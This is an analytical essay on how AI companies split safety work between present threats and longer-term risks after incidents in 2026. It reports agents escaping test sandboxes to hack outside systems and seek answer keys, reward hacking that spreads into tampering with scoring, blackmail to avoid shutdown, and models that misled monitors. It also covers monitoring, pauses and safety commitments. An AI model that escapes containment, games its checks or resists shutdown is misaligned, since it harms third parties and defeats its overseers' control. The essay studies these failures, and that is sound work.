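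Meta made a similar mistake. In early August it disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system after an independent testing company misconfigured the model's internet access, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. That two companies had the same gap in the same summer suggests the cause lay partly in how the industry arranges its testing, not only in what Anthropic chose to work on in April.

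The argument that the drive crowded out longer-term safety work is weak but has some merit. Engineers who leave product work for security add to the total safety effort, and so do researchers who stop making models more capable. The figure of 150 somewhat overstates the addition, because reliability work also keeps a product running for its customers. The effect on longer-term risks depends on what other research the drive superseded. Anthropic doesn't specify whether this included alignment research on future models. If it did, the drive set back longer-term safety by an amount that no one outside the company can estimate.

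### OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards turned down. AI agents escaped from the test environment, broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems, and then broke into Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* reports that they escaped through a previously unknown bug and were looking for the answers to their test.

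Casar cites OpenAI's own report that an internal team noticed unauthorised communication between the models in late May, but nobody passed on how significant it was. This matches Dillon and Tinsley's finding that people feel little alarm at an event that has done no damage. This warning may also look clearer in hindsight than it did at the time, since staff may have noticed other oddities that spring which came to nothing.

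OpenAI then slowed down, partly because of the breach and partly because it decided on August 7 that its next model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that its safety rules call "Critical". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first pauses, when the company's largest planned training run was still on hold. That run restarted on August 28, according to a later OpenAI post, *Path to Astra* (2026). The table compares OpenAI's pauses with Anthropic's.

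| When in 2026 | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Mythos Preview's training, to restart from an earlier point | Three days of training lost |
| April | Anthropic | Changes to training environments | About a month |
| July | OpenAI | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use internet tools | Until each workload had new controls |
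| July–August | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks for most of the environments |
| Summer | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| Summer | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28, by OpenAI's later account |
| September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until it has more safeguards |

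Accounts of what caused the September pause differ. Press Trust of India traced it to an agent that got past an internet filter during training on September 20, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. A few days later, OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026).

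These decisions count against a simple version of the race argument, in which no company dares to stop while its rivals continue. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February but still paused parts of its work in the summer. In an interview reported in Exame's *'Precisamos levar os riscos a sério'* (2026), Brockman said OpenAI had slowed several runs and made a very painful adjustment to many of its processes. But most of the pauses were short or partial, and Axios points out that neither company was stopping. A company can pause for two weeks if it expects to keep its place, and one that has just hacked a third party also has lawsuits and regulators to think about. So the pauses show that an incident can outweigh competition for a few weeks, but not whether it would for six months.

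Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, told Fortune that the changes of pace were a good first step. But he wanted predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify, and he thought the companies still lacked serious preventive controls. The lack of controls matters more for the division of effort, because a company that pauses still has to decide which danger to address in the extra time.

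OpenAI spent much of the time on isolation and monitoring, which protect against models it already has. Its new monitoring system checks a model's internal activity at every step and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. Staff are supposed to halt the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored.

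That 20% isn't directly comparable with the 20% promised in 2023, because the two are shares of different totals. If monitored inference took up a quarter of all OpenAI's computing power, monitoring would use 5% of the total. The more important difference is how the two kinds of work get their computing power. Superalignment had to ask for it, and executives could refuse without interrupting training. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, on any model at least as capable as one it calls Sol. This training can't proceed without monitoring, so the computing power used for monitoring grows whenever training does. OpenAI could change this rule, but while it stands, monitoring doesn't need an influential supporter to get computing power.

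OpenAI did give longer-term research some protection. When it moved its work to more secure systems, it moved safety and alignment projects first. The need to set an order implies that the emergency had interrupted some of these projects, so OpenAI probably lost some alignment work briefly and then deliberately limited the loss. The company has also promised to invest aggressively in alignment research. After only a few months, it is too early to tell whether its attention to safety will fade as the drug companies' did.

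### The Preparedness team and three dismissals

Preparedness was OpenAI's team for judging whether a model could cause a catastrophe. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded it at the end of July, weeks after the breach. Constantin (2026) repeated the report in *OpenAI preparedness team*. A day later she added OpenAI's denial and admitted that her publication should have asked the company for comment first. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

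The two sides agree on most of the facts but dispute whether people who work on different subjects under one manager are still a team. Senior staff in existing teams now handle separate subjects, such as biological risks and hacking. OpenAI also lists self-improving AI and says that all the leaders report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job, although Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* refers to staff cuts.

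The arrangement could protect longer-term work or weaken it. Holmström and Milgrom's argument for giving different tasks to different people favours the arrangement, since a specialist in self-improving AI is harder to reassign when hackers are in the news. But Constantin objected in the original article that no single team now had the whole picture. After a summer like that of 2026, the leader for hacking will argue hardest for resources, and only the head of safety is left to weigh that claim against the others. Comparing how many people and chips each subject had before and after July would show which effect was stronger.

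The motive for the change is also uncertain. According to Engadget, OpenAI described it as "streamlining" before it sells shares to the public, and Altman had asked staff to drop "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. This suggests that the pressure came from investors, as in the survey of financial executives, and that the breach may have had nothing to do with the change.

OpenAI had also changed who oversees safety earlier in the year. Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* (2026), a small site's summary of reporting by The Information, says that safety now came under the chief research officer, Mark Chen, and security under Brockman, and that OpenAI had dissolved its Mission Alignment team in February. Brockman, who called allocating computing power the hardest problem at OpenAI, said in the interview reported by Exame that he leaves decisions about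 research chips to "Mark or Jakob". If "Mark" is Chen, the executive responsible for safety also helps to decide how many chips it gets. Superalignment had no such advocate after November 2023, but an advocate who must also deliver more capable models has a reason to refuse safety teams' requests for chips.

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a research organisation that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, managed safety programmes.

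OpenAI said the three dismissed employees had mishandled sensitive information, and did not link the dismissals to the breach or to METR. Korbak says the company told him orally, but never in writing, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. Wang says the company accused her of reading an executive's email through access it had given her for recruiting and had failed to remove when she asked. In a joint letter, the three warned that the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak and might be used as an excuse to give outside auditors less access.

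If their account is right, OpenAI's leaders did what threat rigidity predicts and restricted information after a shock, just when they needed more of it. OpenAI's account is that it enforced its rules on confidential information, which are themselves a security measure. Neither side has published evidence that would show which account is right. In either case, the company lost people who had studied its most serious incident closely.

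### Security as a business

In the autumn OpenAI began to sell protection against the kind of danger that had embarrassed it in July. *OpenAI is hosting 300 security leaders at its HQ on Thursday* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the company had invited the group for September 3 and that Brockman was expected to announce wider access to its tools. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity* presents him as the main force behind the change. The title of another article in The Information, *OpenAI’s Roadmap To Making Cyber Bigger Than Coding Remains Blurry*, suggests both a large ambition and some doubt about it.

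OpenAI argues publicly that defenders have a short period in which AI can help them more than it helps attackers. In October the company urged governments to use this "defender's window" to secure old software and weak systems before hacking tools spread. On November 2 it announced its next internal "security sprint", in which staff and outside researchers, including those from Cathedral, would use OpenAI's models to attack the company's systems and find weak points.

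Three days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a limited group of customers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), which draws on reporting by CyberScoop and TechCrunch, says the model had found at least 81 new flaws in the Firefox web browser. In a separate search of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, OpenAI prepared patches for 948 possible problems at a cost of $1.2 million. An OpenAI researcher said the company was giving a "significant amount" of its frontier computing power, without charge, to finding and fixing flaws in free software. BuzzArena's *OpenAI développe des IA qui exploitent des failles* (2026) reports that on November 12 OpenAI presented two products that look for weaknesses in customers' code and prepare repairs, and remarks that a company that warns of AI's dangers was now selling protection from them.

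Security can therefore bring in money, so it isn't the handicap that the race model assumes. Safety work that customers will pay for doesn't need a promise to protect it. It also produces the quick, visible results that draw organisations towards exploitation, since customers can count repaired flaws within a week. Research on controlling a much more capable successor has no customers yet and few results to show.

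If both kinds of work use the same chips, success in the first could crowd out the second without anyone choosing that outcome. This is only a prediction so far. The "significant amount" is not quantified, and those chips might otherwise have gone to ordinary products. The two kinds of work also overlap, because OpenAI's training for GPT-6 Cyber included a simulation of the Hugging Face incident and efforts to reduce reward hacking.

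### What published research shows

Published research gives a broader but much rougher picture of Google DeepMind's and Meta's safety effort than the incidents do. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. With help from one of OpenAI's models, they classed 1,178 of them, about one in eight, as research on safety and reliability.

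Over time, the companies' safety papers dealt more with alignment and pre-release testing and less with problems that appear once people use a product, such as bias. Only 4% of company papers dealt with areas like persuasion, misinformation, medicine, finance and copyright, compared with 6% of university papers. Strauss and colleagues suspect this is because a company has little to gain commercially from publishing proof that its product harms customers. They cite lawsuits over chatbots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves as a sign of what the research has neglected.

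The figures can't show how companies divided their effort between present and later dangers, because "before release" doesn't mean "longer-term". Strauss and colleagues count as alignment the training that makes today's chatbots follow instructions, which a company needs in order to sell them, so a paper on that training falls into the same category as one on controlling superintelligence. The figures therefore don't establish that companies neglected present harms, which would be the opposite of what the mechanisms predict.

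Paper counts are also a poor measure of effort in general. Superalignment published research in December 2023 while executives were turning down its requests for chips, and the team would have looked productive by a count of its papers. Anthropic's 150 engineers could spend a spring closing accounts and blocking network traffic without writing a single paper. Companies keep much of their security work secret for good reason, and Strauss and colleagues note that they increasingly keep research findings internal too.

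The method also introduces distortions. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, the documents in which developers report safety tests on a new model, so they missed a large part of the published work on present threats. They took papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites but not from Meta's, which probably makes Meta look less active than it is. They divided credit for each paper by the share of authors from each institution, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI, regardless of how much computing power the research used.

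## Whether work on present threats reduces later ones

When OpenAI uses computing power to monitor its current models, less may be left for longer-term research, but the monitoring may also make a future model safer. *Transfer* occurs when work on one danger also reduces another. With enough transfer, moving people to a present threat sets back longer-term work much less than one would expect from the number of people moved.

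Work on present threats can reduce later ones in three ways. A technique can keep working, as when a method for finding faulty training tasks still finds them for a much more capable model. People can carry over skills and habits, so an engineer who has cut unneeded access to model weights will probably set up the next system more carefully. Institutional changes can also outlast the emergency that prompted them. After its 2026 incidents, Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access to its transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks, and added three simulated scenarios to its standard pre-release tests. The investigation will end, but the scenarios will remain in the tests for later models unless someone removes them.

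Some habits do harm when they carry over to later systems. A company that got used to releasing chatbots first and fixing them later may do the same with agents that can break into other people's computers.

### How transfer changes the best split

In the earlier example of 100 safety staff, the best split outside an emergency was 60 people on present threats and 40 on longer-term risks. That assumed work on present threats did nothing to reduce longer-term risks. Suppose instead that each person on present threats also does a fraction t of what a full-time specialist does for longer-term risks. With n people on present threats, the total benefit is 3 ln(n) + 2 ln(100 − n + tn), which is highest at n = 60/(1 − t). If t is 0.2, the best number on present threats rises to 75. If t is 0.4, it rises to all 100, who together do as much for longer-term risks as the 40 specialists did.

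This depends on every longer-term risk having a present counterpart. Suppose half of the longer-term weight belongs to risks that present work doesn't reduce, and t is 0.4 for the other half. Without transfer, 20 specialists would work on each half. With transfer, the 20 whose subject overlaps with present work should move to present work, and the other 20 should stay where they are. A manager who knows only that present work helps "on average" would probably move some of the wrong people.

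### The argument for iterative deployment

OpenAI has relied on transfer through iterative deployment, using the problems in each release to improve its safeguards for the next. The argument for it has four premises:

- Failures appear early, in weaker systems, where the developer can notice them.
- The early failures are survivable.
- What the developer learns from them also holds for stronger systems.
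- The developer applies the lessons before the stronger systems arrive.

All four were fairly plausible for chatbots. If a chatbot gave rude or false answers, users complained, the harm was usually limited, and the developer could retrain the model before building the next one. (The user in crisis, whose fate the company may never learn, was already an exception.)

David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches, agrees that the method worked well for chatbots. He resigned after three and a half years at the company and wrote in an essay in *The Atlantic* on October 3, 2026, that "the time for trial and error is over" (The Business Times, *‘Time for trial and error is over’*). He told the American broadcaster NPR that agents acting in the world need far more rigour and redundancy than was necessary even a few months earlier (WBOI, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson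 warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

### Surviving the failures and noticing them

Robinson's main objection is about whether the failures are survivable. Trial and error "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", he wrote in a passage quoted by Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), and the failures are growing in scale as systems become more capable. If he is right, a developer can learn from every failure and still face greater expected harm. Suppose the chance of a serious failure halves with each generation of models, from 40% to 20% to 10%, but each generation's failures do three times as much harm as the last. The expected harm then rises from 0.4 units to 0.6 to 0.9.

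The failures so far have been survivable. In the worst of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. Those victims could recover, but Robinson's near-term fear is an attack on power, water or nuclear command systems, where even one failure might do irreparable harm.

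The incidents also give mixed support to the premise that failures appear early. They did appear before any model could do catastrophic damage, but Anthropic was slow to see them. Its July search of about 141,000 transcripts missed a group of tests that had also had internet access. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, staff found a fourth incident, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had caused in January, months before the April incident that had seemed to be the earliest. The model had tried to abandon the task eight times. If someone had read that transcript in January, Anthropic would have had its warning before the other three incidents. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan picked out, and found nothing else as serious.

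All four incidents happened in Anthropic's pre-release tests, and the Hugging Face breach also began in a test. Releasing a product in stages limits the harm it does to early users, but it can't limit harm that happens before release. Developers need to test highly capable agents with the kind of caution they used to reserve for the launch.

### What "iterative deployment" licensed

OpenAI's reply to Robinson addresses the last premise, that the developer acts in time. A spokesperson said the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It is also working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. The pauses of 2026 support this reply, and OpenAI's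 forecast about Astra was one reason for them. But most of them followed a failure, and Robinson objects that the next failure may be much bigger.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, responded to the essay that he regretted helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the exchange that followed in his newsletter, thezvi. Brundage still thought developers should learn from experience what they can't learn without it. He objected to releasing products with known flaws, because this speeds up releases without speeding up learning. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" replied that iterative deployment had been a massive success, and that if it was now too dangerous to go much further, people would have learned this *through* iterative deployment. Brundage then said he regretted only that the term had ended up "giving license to sloppiness".

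Roon's reply has some force, since the incidents of 2026 persuaded people whom years of theoretical warnings had not. But developers can rely on failures to show them that a method has become too dangerous only if those failures are survivable. Roon also credits release with lessons that came largely from testing. Brundage's distinction is more useful to a manager because it suggests a check before each launch. The developer can list the flaws it knows about, then list what it could learn from the release but not from a closed test. If the second list is empty, the developer may still have a commercial reason to launch, but it can't justify the launch as a way of learning.

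Robinson also thinks OpenAI lacks people who could have taught it better habits. As far as he knows, he never met a colleague there with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI when Robinson did, called this part of the criticism "substantial and correct". Achiam said that practices good enough for the models of 2025 were no longer enough to prevent serious incidents. Bringing in experts from aviation or nuclear power would be another kind of transfer, because it would apply lessons from dangers that other people have already learned to manage.

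### Training a model on 80 flawed tasks

The premise that lessons carry over to stronger systems is the hardest to test, because those systems don't exist yet. Anthropic has run tests on a closely related question, whether a minor fault in today's training causes a much more serious one.

Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, trained a large Claude model on 80 real training environments that rewarded cheating. Models had cheated in some of these during actual training runs, and reviewers had found that the rest were open to cheating. Qi and colleagues then put the model into simulations where another AI system simulated the computers it attacked, so nothing the model did could reach a real target.

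Besides cheating at its exercises, the model left its simulated test environment and attacked other organisations' simulated systems to get an answer key, sometimes after describing those systems as real. It would also tamper with its own scoring, and it gave advice on biological weapons when a grader would reward it for doing so. Before it was trained on flawed tasks, the model had never carried out an unauthorised attack. In a later simulation based on the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic found that the model trained on flawed tasks attacked in 38% of runs (margin of error about 26% to 52%), while eight of the company's ordinary models never did.

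Comparing a model with its earlier version gives strong evidence that the flawed training caused the change. A team that repairs flawed training environments to get better code this month is therefore probably also preventing something much worse than bad code. Anthropic suspects that its spring repairs prevented more severe incidents, and that the faults it missed may have contributed to the incidents that happened.

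That last inference is weaker. The experiment used only environments known to be flawed, which were a minority in Anthropic's ordinary training, so removing the last few flaws from a mostly clean set may achieve less than the experiment suggests. The experiment also shows that learning to cheat led to greater harm in the same model, but not that a repair made today will protect a much more capable successor. Finally, the model seemed well behaved wherever there was no obvious score to win. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek rewards beyond its task, which are the behaviours that people who worry about loss of control fear most.

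### Checks from other models

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce an earlier Anthropic result on the same subject, using models whose workings anyone can examine. They trained four of these models on programming problems that a model could pass by tricking the tests. When the instructions described the tricks but told the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat under most training settings.

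Broader misconduct was much less consistent. One small model framed an innocent colleague in 71% of runs of one test but misbehaved in only 3% to 11% of runs on three others. The largest of the four models became significantly better behaved on average in the same set-up. Golechha and colleagues suggest that bigger models might generalise more strongly, so these results don't contradict Anthropic's. Still, cheating at code won't always lead to broader misconduct, and fixing it won't always prevent that misconduct.

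As another check, the table compares successive Anthropic models, listed roughly from oldest to newest, on two simulated tests. The first was a hacking exercise with no solution inside the permitted limits, and it measured how often a model did something severely harmful. The second covered ordinary software work and measured how often a model tried to leave its test environment.

| Claude model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Attempted to leave in software work |
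|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Attempts to leave fell sharply, apart from a jump with Mythos 5. This overall fall fits Anthropic's view that removing flawed environments has helped its newer models. The hacking exercise is less encouraging because Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5, the comparison Anthropic emphasises, but worse than Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Either column could mislead, since an AI system ran the tests and tried to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic doubts that the tests rank the models precisely. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main cause of the differences but hasn't confirmed this.

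Repairs aimed at one known fault also have a mixed record. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from across the industry would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional story to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs, but no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so at all. It also describes the research behind that improvement, which found that training directly on the situations in a test can suppress the fault there without preventing it in unfamiliar situations. The models behind the 2026 incidents came after Haiku 4.5 and belonged to generations with perfect scores on the blackmail test, but they still broke into strangers' computers.

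Broader training seems to carry over better. Anthropic found that adding training environments designed to teach good conduct reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept out of training. A developer that wants its present work to help later should therefore prefer fixes that improve scores on tests the team making them has never seen.

### Faults that pre-release tests miss

Developers can't repair a fault until someone finds it. Anthropic's audits had missed the problem behind its incidents because none included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. The company has since added one but expects other gaps remain. Qi and colleagues also found Anthropic's deliberately corrupted model very hard to identify with ordinary alignment tests, even though they knew exactly how they had corrupted it.

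Robinson adds that a model may recognise an alignment test, aim for a good score and behave quite differently in use, as reported in Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. Anthropic found the opposite pattern in its hacking exercise, where models did severe harm only when they treated the situation as at least partly fake. This isn't reassuring, because Mythos 5 also kept describing its surroundings as a simulation when it was on the real internet. In reruns of that incident, evidence that the surroundings were real barely changed its actions until the evidence was unambiguous. It also admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

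A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *anthropic has some alignment problems* points out that a model that never cheats in repaired training environments may have learned never to cheat, or to cheat only when it would benefit from it. Models of both kinds would behave identically until they had an opportunity to cheat in use. Fixing the environments still helps, because it gives the model less practice at cheating, but the absence of cheating afterwards doesn't show which of the two it learned.

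The search for early failures still has some value. The blackmail in Anthropic's fictional tests was later followed by a similar but small incident in public. After a volunteer who maintained a popular software library rejected an autonomous agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. Anthropic describes this as a real-world warning sign in its account of simulations run on models from six developers in the summer of 2026.

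### How far ordinary safety engineering can go

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that if most later dangers are larger versions of present ones, familiar engineering should cover most of them. They expect people to give AI consequential powers slowly, after it has proved reliable in less important jobs, so a system that misreads its instructions should fail in those jobs first. For the remaining dangers, they rely on methods that other industries already use, such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and limits on what each system can access.

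The 2026 incidents provide good evidence for this view. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if its testing partner had sealed the environments from the internet as intended. The company had been relying largely on one layer of protection. In retrospective tests, it found that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked all three main incidents, and that its newest live monitors reliably catch such behaviour. If three layers each miss one attack in ten and fail independently, only one attack in a thousand gets through.

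But the layers may not fail independently. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which checks a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning that its surroundings were simulated misled the monitor too. If one misleading argument can get past all three layers, the figure goes back to one in ten. The corrupted Claude model also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of early failure, since it could have done well in many less important jobs before it had anything to gain by cheating. Confidence in this position should fall if one model is shown to repeatedly defeat several well-built, separate protections for the same underlying reason. It would rise if several generations of much more capable models, under close monitoring, brought no increase in serious incidents.

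Robinson agrees with only part of this view. He wants AI companies to run like nuclear plants and busy airports, with enough redundancy that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. But he thinks developers need new science before they build much more capable systems, because nobody yet knows how to get such systems to make safe choices when nobody is watching. Mowshowitz describes him as not very worried about existential risk. But a week after the essay appeared, Robinson told NPR that loss of control worried him most, though he thought it was "still a little ways out". Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* reports that he joined OpenAI as a sceptic about catastrophic risk and is no longer sure that those who warn of it are wrong.

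### Whether superhuman systems need different work

Mowshowitz welcomes Robinson's proposals as far better than what companies do now, but thinks they suit the systems of six months earlier and won't be enough for those of six months later. Safety engineering deals mostly with failures that don't adapt, such as a worn pump breaking down, whereas an AI system trying to escape might wait for a gap in its safeguards. Redundancy helps against independent accidents, but much less against a system that looks for a weakness common to every layer of protection.

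On this view, iterative deployment fails where it matters most, because a developer can't learn from a failure it doesn't survive. Habits that prevent today's incidents could also make staff overconfident. Mowshowitz reports meeting people at Anthropic who believe better operations will be enough, and he thinks they are treating every problem as an ordinary one.

His position still allows that present work can do much to reduce later risks. A laboratory that can't seal a test environment today is unlikely to contain a more capable system, so present security work may be necessary, though far from sufficient. In the staffing example, Mowshowitz would give more weight to dangers that present work doesn't address, so he would keep more specialists on them through an emergency.

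A blind test could give him some reason to change his mind. Developers would settle on a repair using weaker models, apply it unchanged to a much stronger one, and let outsiders look for faults that the repair team hadn't seen. Success over several generations would show that lessons from weaker models apply to stronger ones. He could object that a system good enough at deception would also pass this test, so researchers would need evidence from inside the model as well as from its behaviour. Failure would be more informative, because a repair that stopped working each time capability rose would be strong evidence for his view.

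### Present harms that accumulate

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions whether catastrophe must come from a more powerful system. She distinguishes *decisive* risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superhuman AI, from *accumulative* ones, in which many smaller harms weaken social and political systems until a shock they could once have absorbed causes a collapse. The slow route to disaster through weakened democracy, which AlgorithmWatch thinks attracts too little attention, is an accumulative risk.

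Her case is strongest where harms interact. False videos may teach people to distrust official messages, so when hackers cut off the electricity, fewer people follow instructions and more get hurt. Studies that count each harm separately would miss this. Where harms interact, a modest reduction in present harm could also prevent a catastrophe. Suppose a society has a reserve of 10 units of resilience, loses 3 a year to AI-related harms and rebuilds 2. The reserve runs out after ten years. If the society cuts the annual harm by a third, to 2, the reserve stays at 10.

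Work on present harms doesn't need to transfer to future systems to reduce accumulative risks, because the later catastrophe would result from those harms building up. But many present harms hurt people badly without reducing society's ability to recover, so a company would be stretching the argument by using it to justify all its current work. Reducing present harms would also do little about a sudden loss of control.

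Kasirzadeh argues from a constructed scenario and an analysis of how systems fail, so the size of the effect is unknown. Researchers could compare places hit by several AI-related harms at once with places hit by one, and measure how long public trust, markets and services take to recover. The case for accumulation would weaken considerably if places recovered fully between shocks and several harms together did no more damage than the same harms apart. It would become much stronger if each shock slowed recovery from the next, and some problems that companies now treat as minor would then deserve a share of the effort reserved for catastrophes.

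## Rules that protect longer-term work under pressure

Unless something stops them, managers usually move effort set aside for catastrophes to more immediate problems. Organisations have tried five devices to prevent this: a protected share of resources, if-then commitments, a safety authority independent of the schedule, temporary reassignment with a way to return, and outside evaluators. Each protects against a different pressure, but most come with a clause or habit that weakens the protection.

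### A protected share

A *protected share* is a minimum portion of staff, money or computing power that managers may not spend on anything else. It protects longer-term work from everyday demands because the team no longer has to argue for its budget every quarter. Leaders first have to define what the share is a percentage of and the period it covers. They then write it into the ordinary budget, decide which work counts towards it, and have someone outside the team check that it is met. OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power left the timing unclear and never became a line in the quarterly budget.

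The best evidence that such shares can last comes from governments. From 1990 the Human Genome Project set aside 3 to 5% of its American budget for research on the ethical, legal and social consequences of genetics. Congress later required by law at least 5% for the part run by the National Institutes of Health. The funding lasted for decades, although critics complained that the research had little influence on policy. A law also protected the Coast Guard's older missions after 2003, but the agency's budget was growing, which makes such protection much easier to maintain.

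Managers usually get around a protected share for longer-term work by relabelling other work. A manager who needs people to fix this month's fault can call the repair longer-term research. The label is sometimes accurate, because a fault such as a model's habit of cheating in training may lead to something worse. Managers can also fill the share with resources nobody else wants, such as old chips. Whoever checks the percentage therefore has to look at the work as well.

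### If-then commitments

An *if-then commitment* is a promise to take a stated precaution once a danger reaches a stated level. An AI company names a danger, such as help with building biological weapons, and describes the model ability that would create it. The company tests each new model for that ability, and if a model has it, the company must put the promised safeguards in place before going any further. Leaders choose the precaution before they know what they will have to give up for it, so present bias and a rival's latest release are less likely to influence the choice. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with such policies.

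The table compares three of them.

| Policy | What triggers it | What the company then owes | What lets it do less |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A model reaches "High" or "Critical" capability | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A model reaches a critical capability level, for example in hacking or automated AI research | A review of the argument for safety before outside launch, and before some large internal uses | Other developers don't adopt similar protections (a condition in the February 2025 version) |
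| Anthropic, February 2026 | A model could significantly help people make chemical or biological weapons | Protections at least as strong as today's, extended to more uses as the danger grows | Without a significant lead over competitors, no duty to pause |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards against a Critical danger even if the company doesn't plan to release the model. But if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements, according to a passage quoted by AiNews. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to stay more protective than the rival, but, as in the earlier race example, that minimum falls whenever the rival becomes less safe.

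The reasoning behind these exceptions is sound for some dangers. If criminals can already get bomb-making help from a rival's model, withholding the same help prevents little harm, so a rival's carelessness is a fair reason to relax some safeguards against misuse. But a second model that escapes its developer's control adds a new danger, whatever the rival's model is doing. Longer-term work mostly depends on safeguards against loss of control, and a rival's carelessness is a poor reason to relax those. OpenAI's wording, as AiNews quotes it, doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of safeguard.

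The clearest test of OpenAI's commitment came with the pauses of August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* gives two reasons for them: the Hugging Face breach and early signs that Astra might be Critical at hacking. OpenAI acted before it had confirmed the second, which is how a commitment of this kind should work. But the two reasons arose within weeks of each other, so nobody can tell whether the commitment would have stopped the training without the embarrassment of the breach.

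A commitment also doesn't cover a danger that has no threshold. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists several risks that OpenAI was studying but had not yet given thresholds, including long-range autonomy, models that copy themselves, models that undermine safeguards, and *sandbagging* (deliberately doing badly on a test). The agents that broke into Hugging Face had undermined their safeguards, yet the threshold that applied to their successor was the one for hacking. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had since begun rewriting the framework.

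The simplest way for a commitment to fail is for the company to withdraw it when it becomes a real constraint, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, and that the company says no security incident prompted the delay. A company can evidently slow down without a rule requiring it to, but it can also end the slowdown whenever it chooses.

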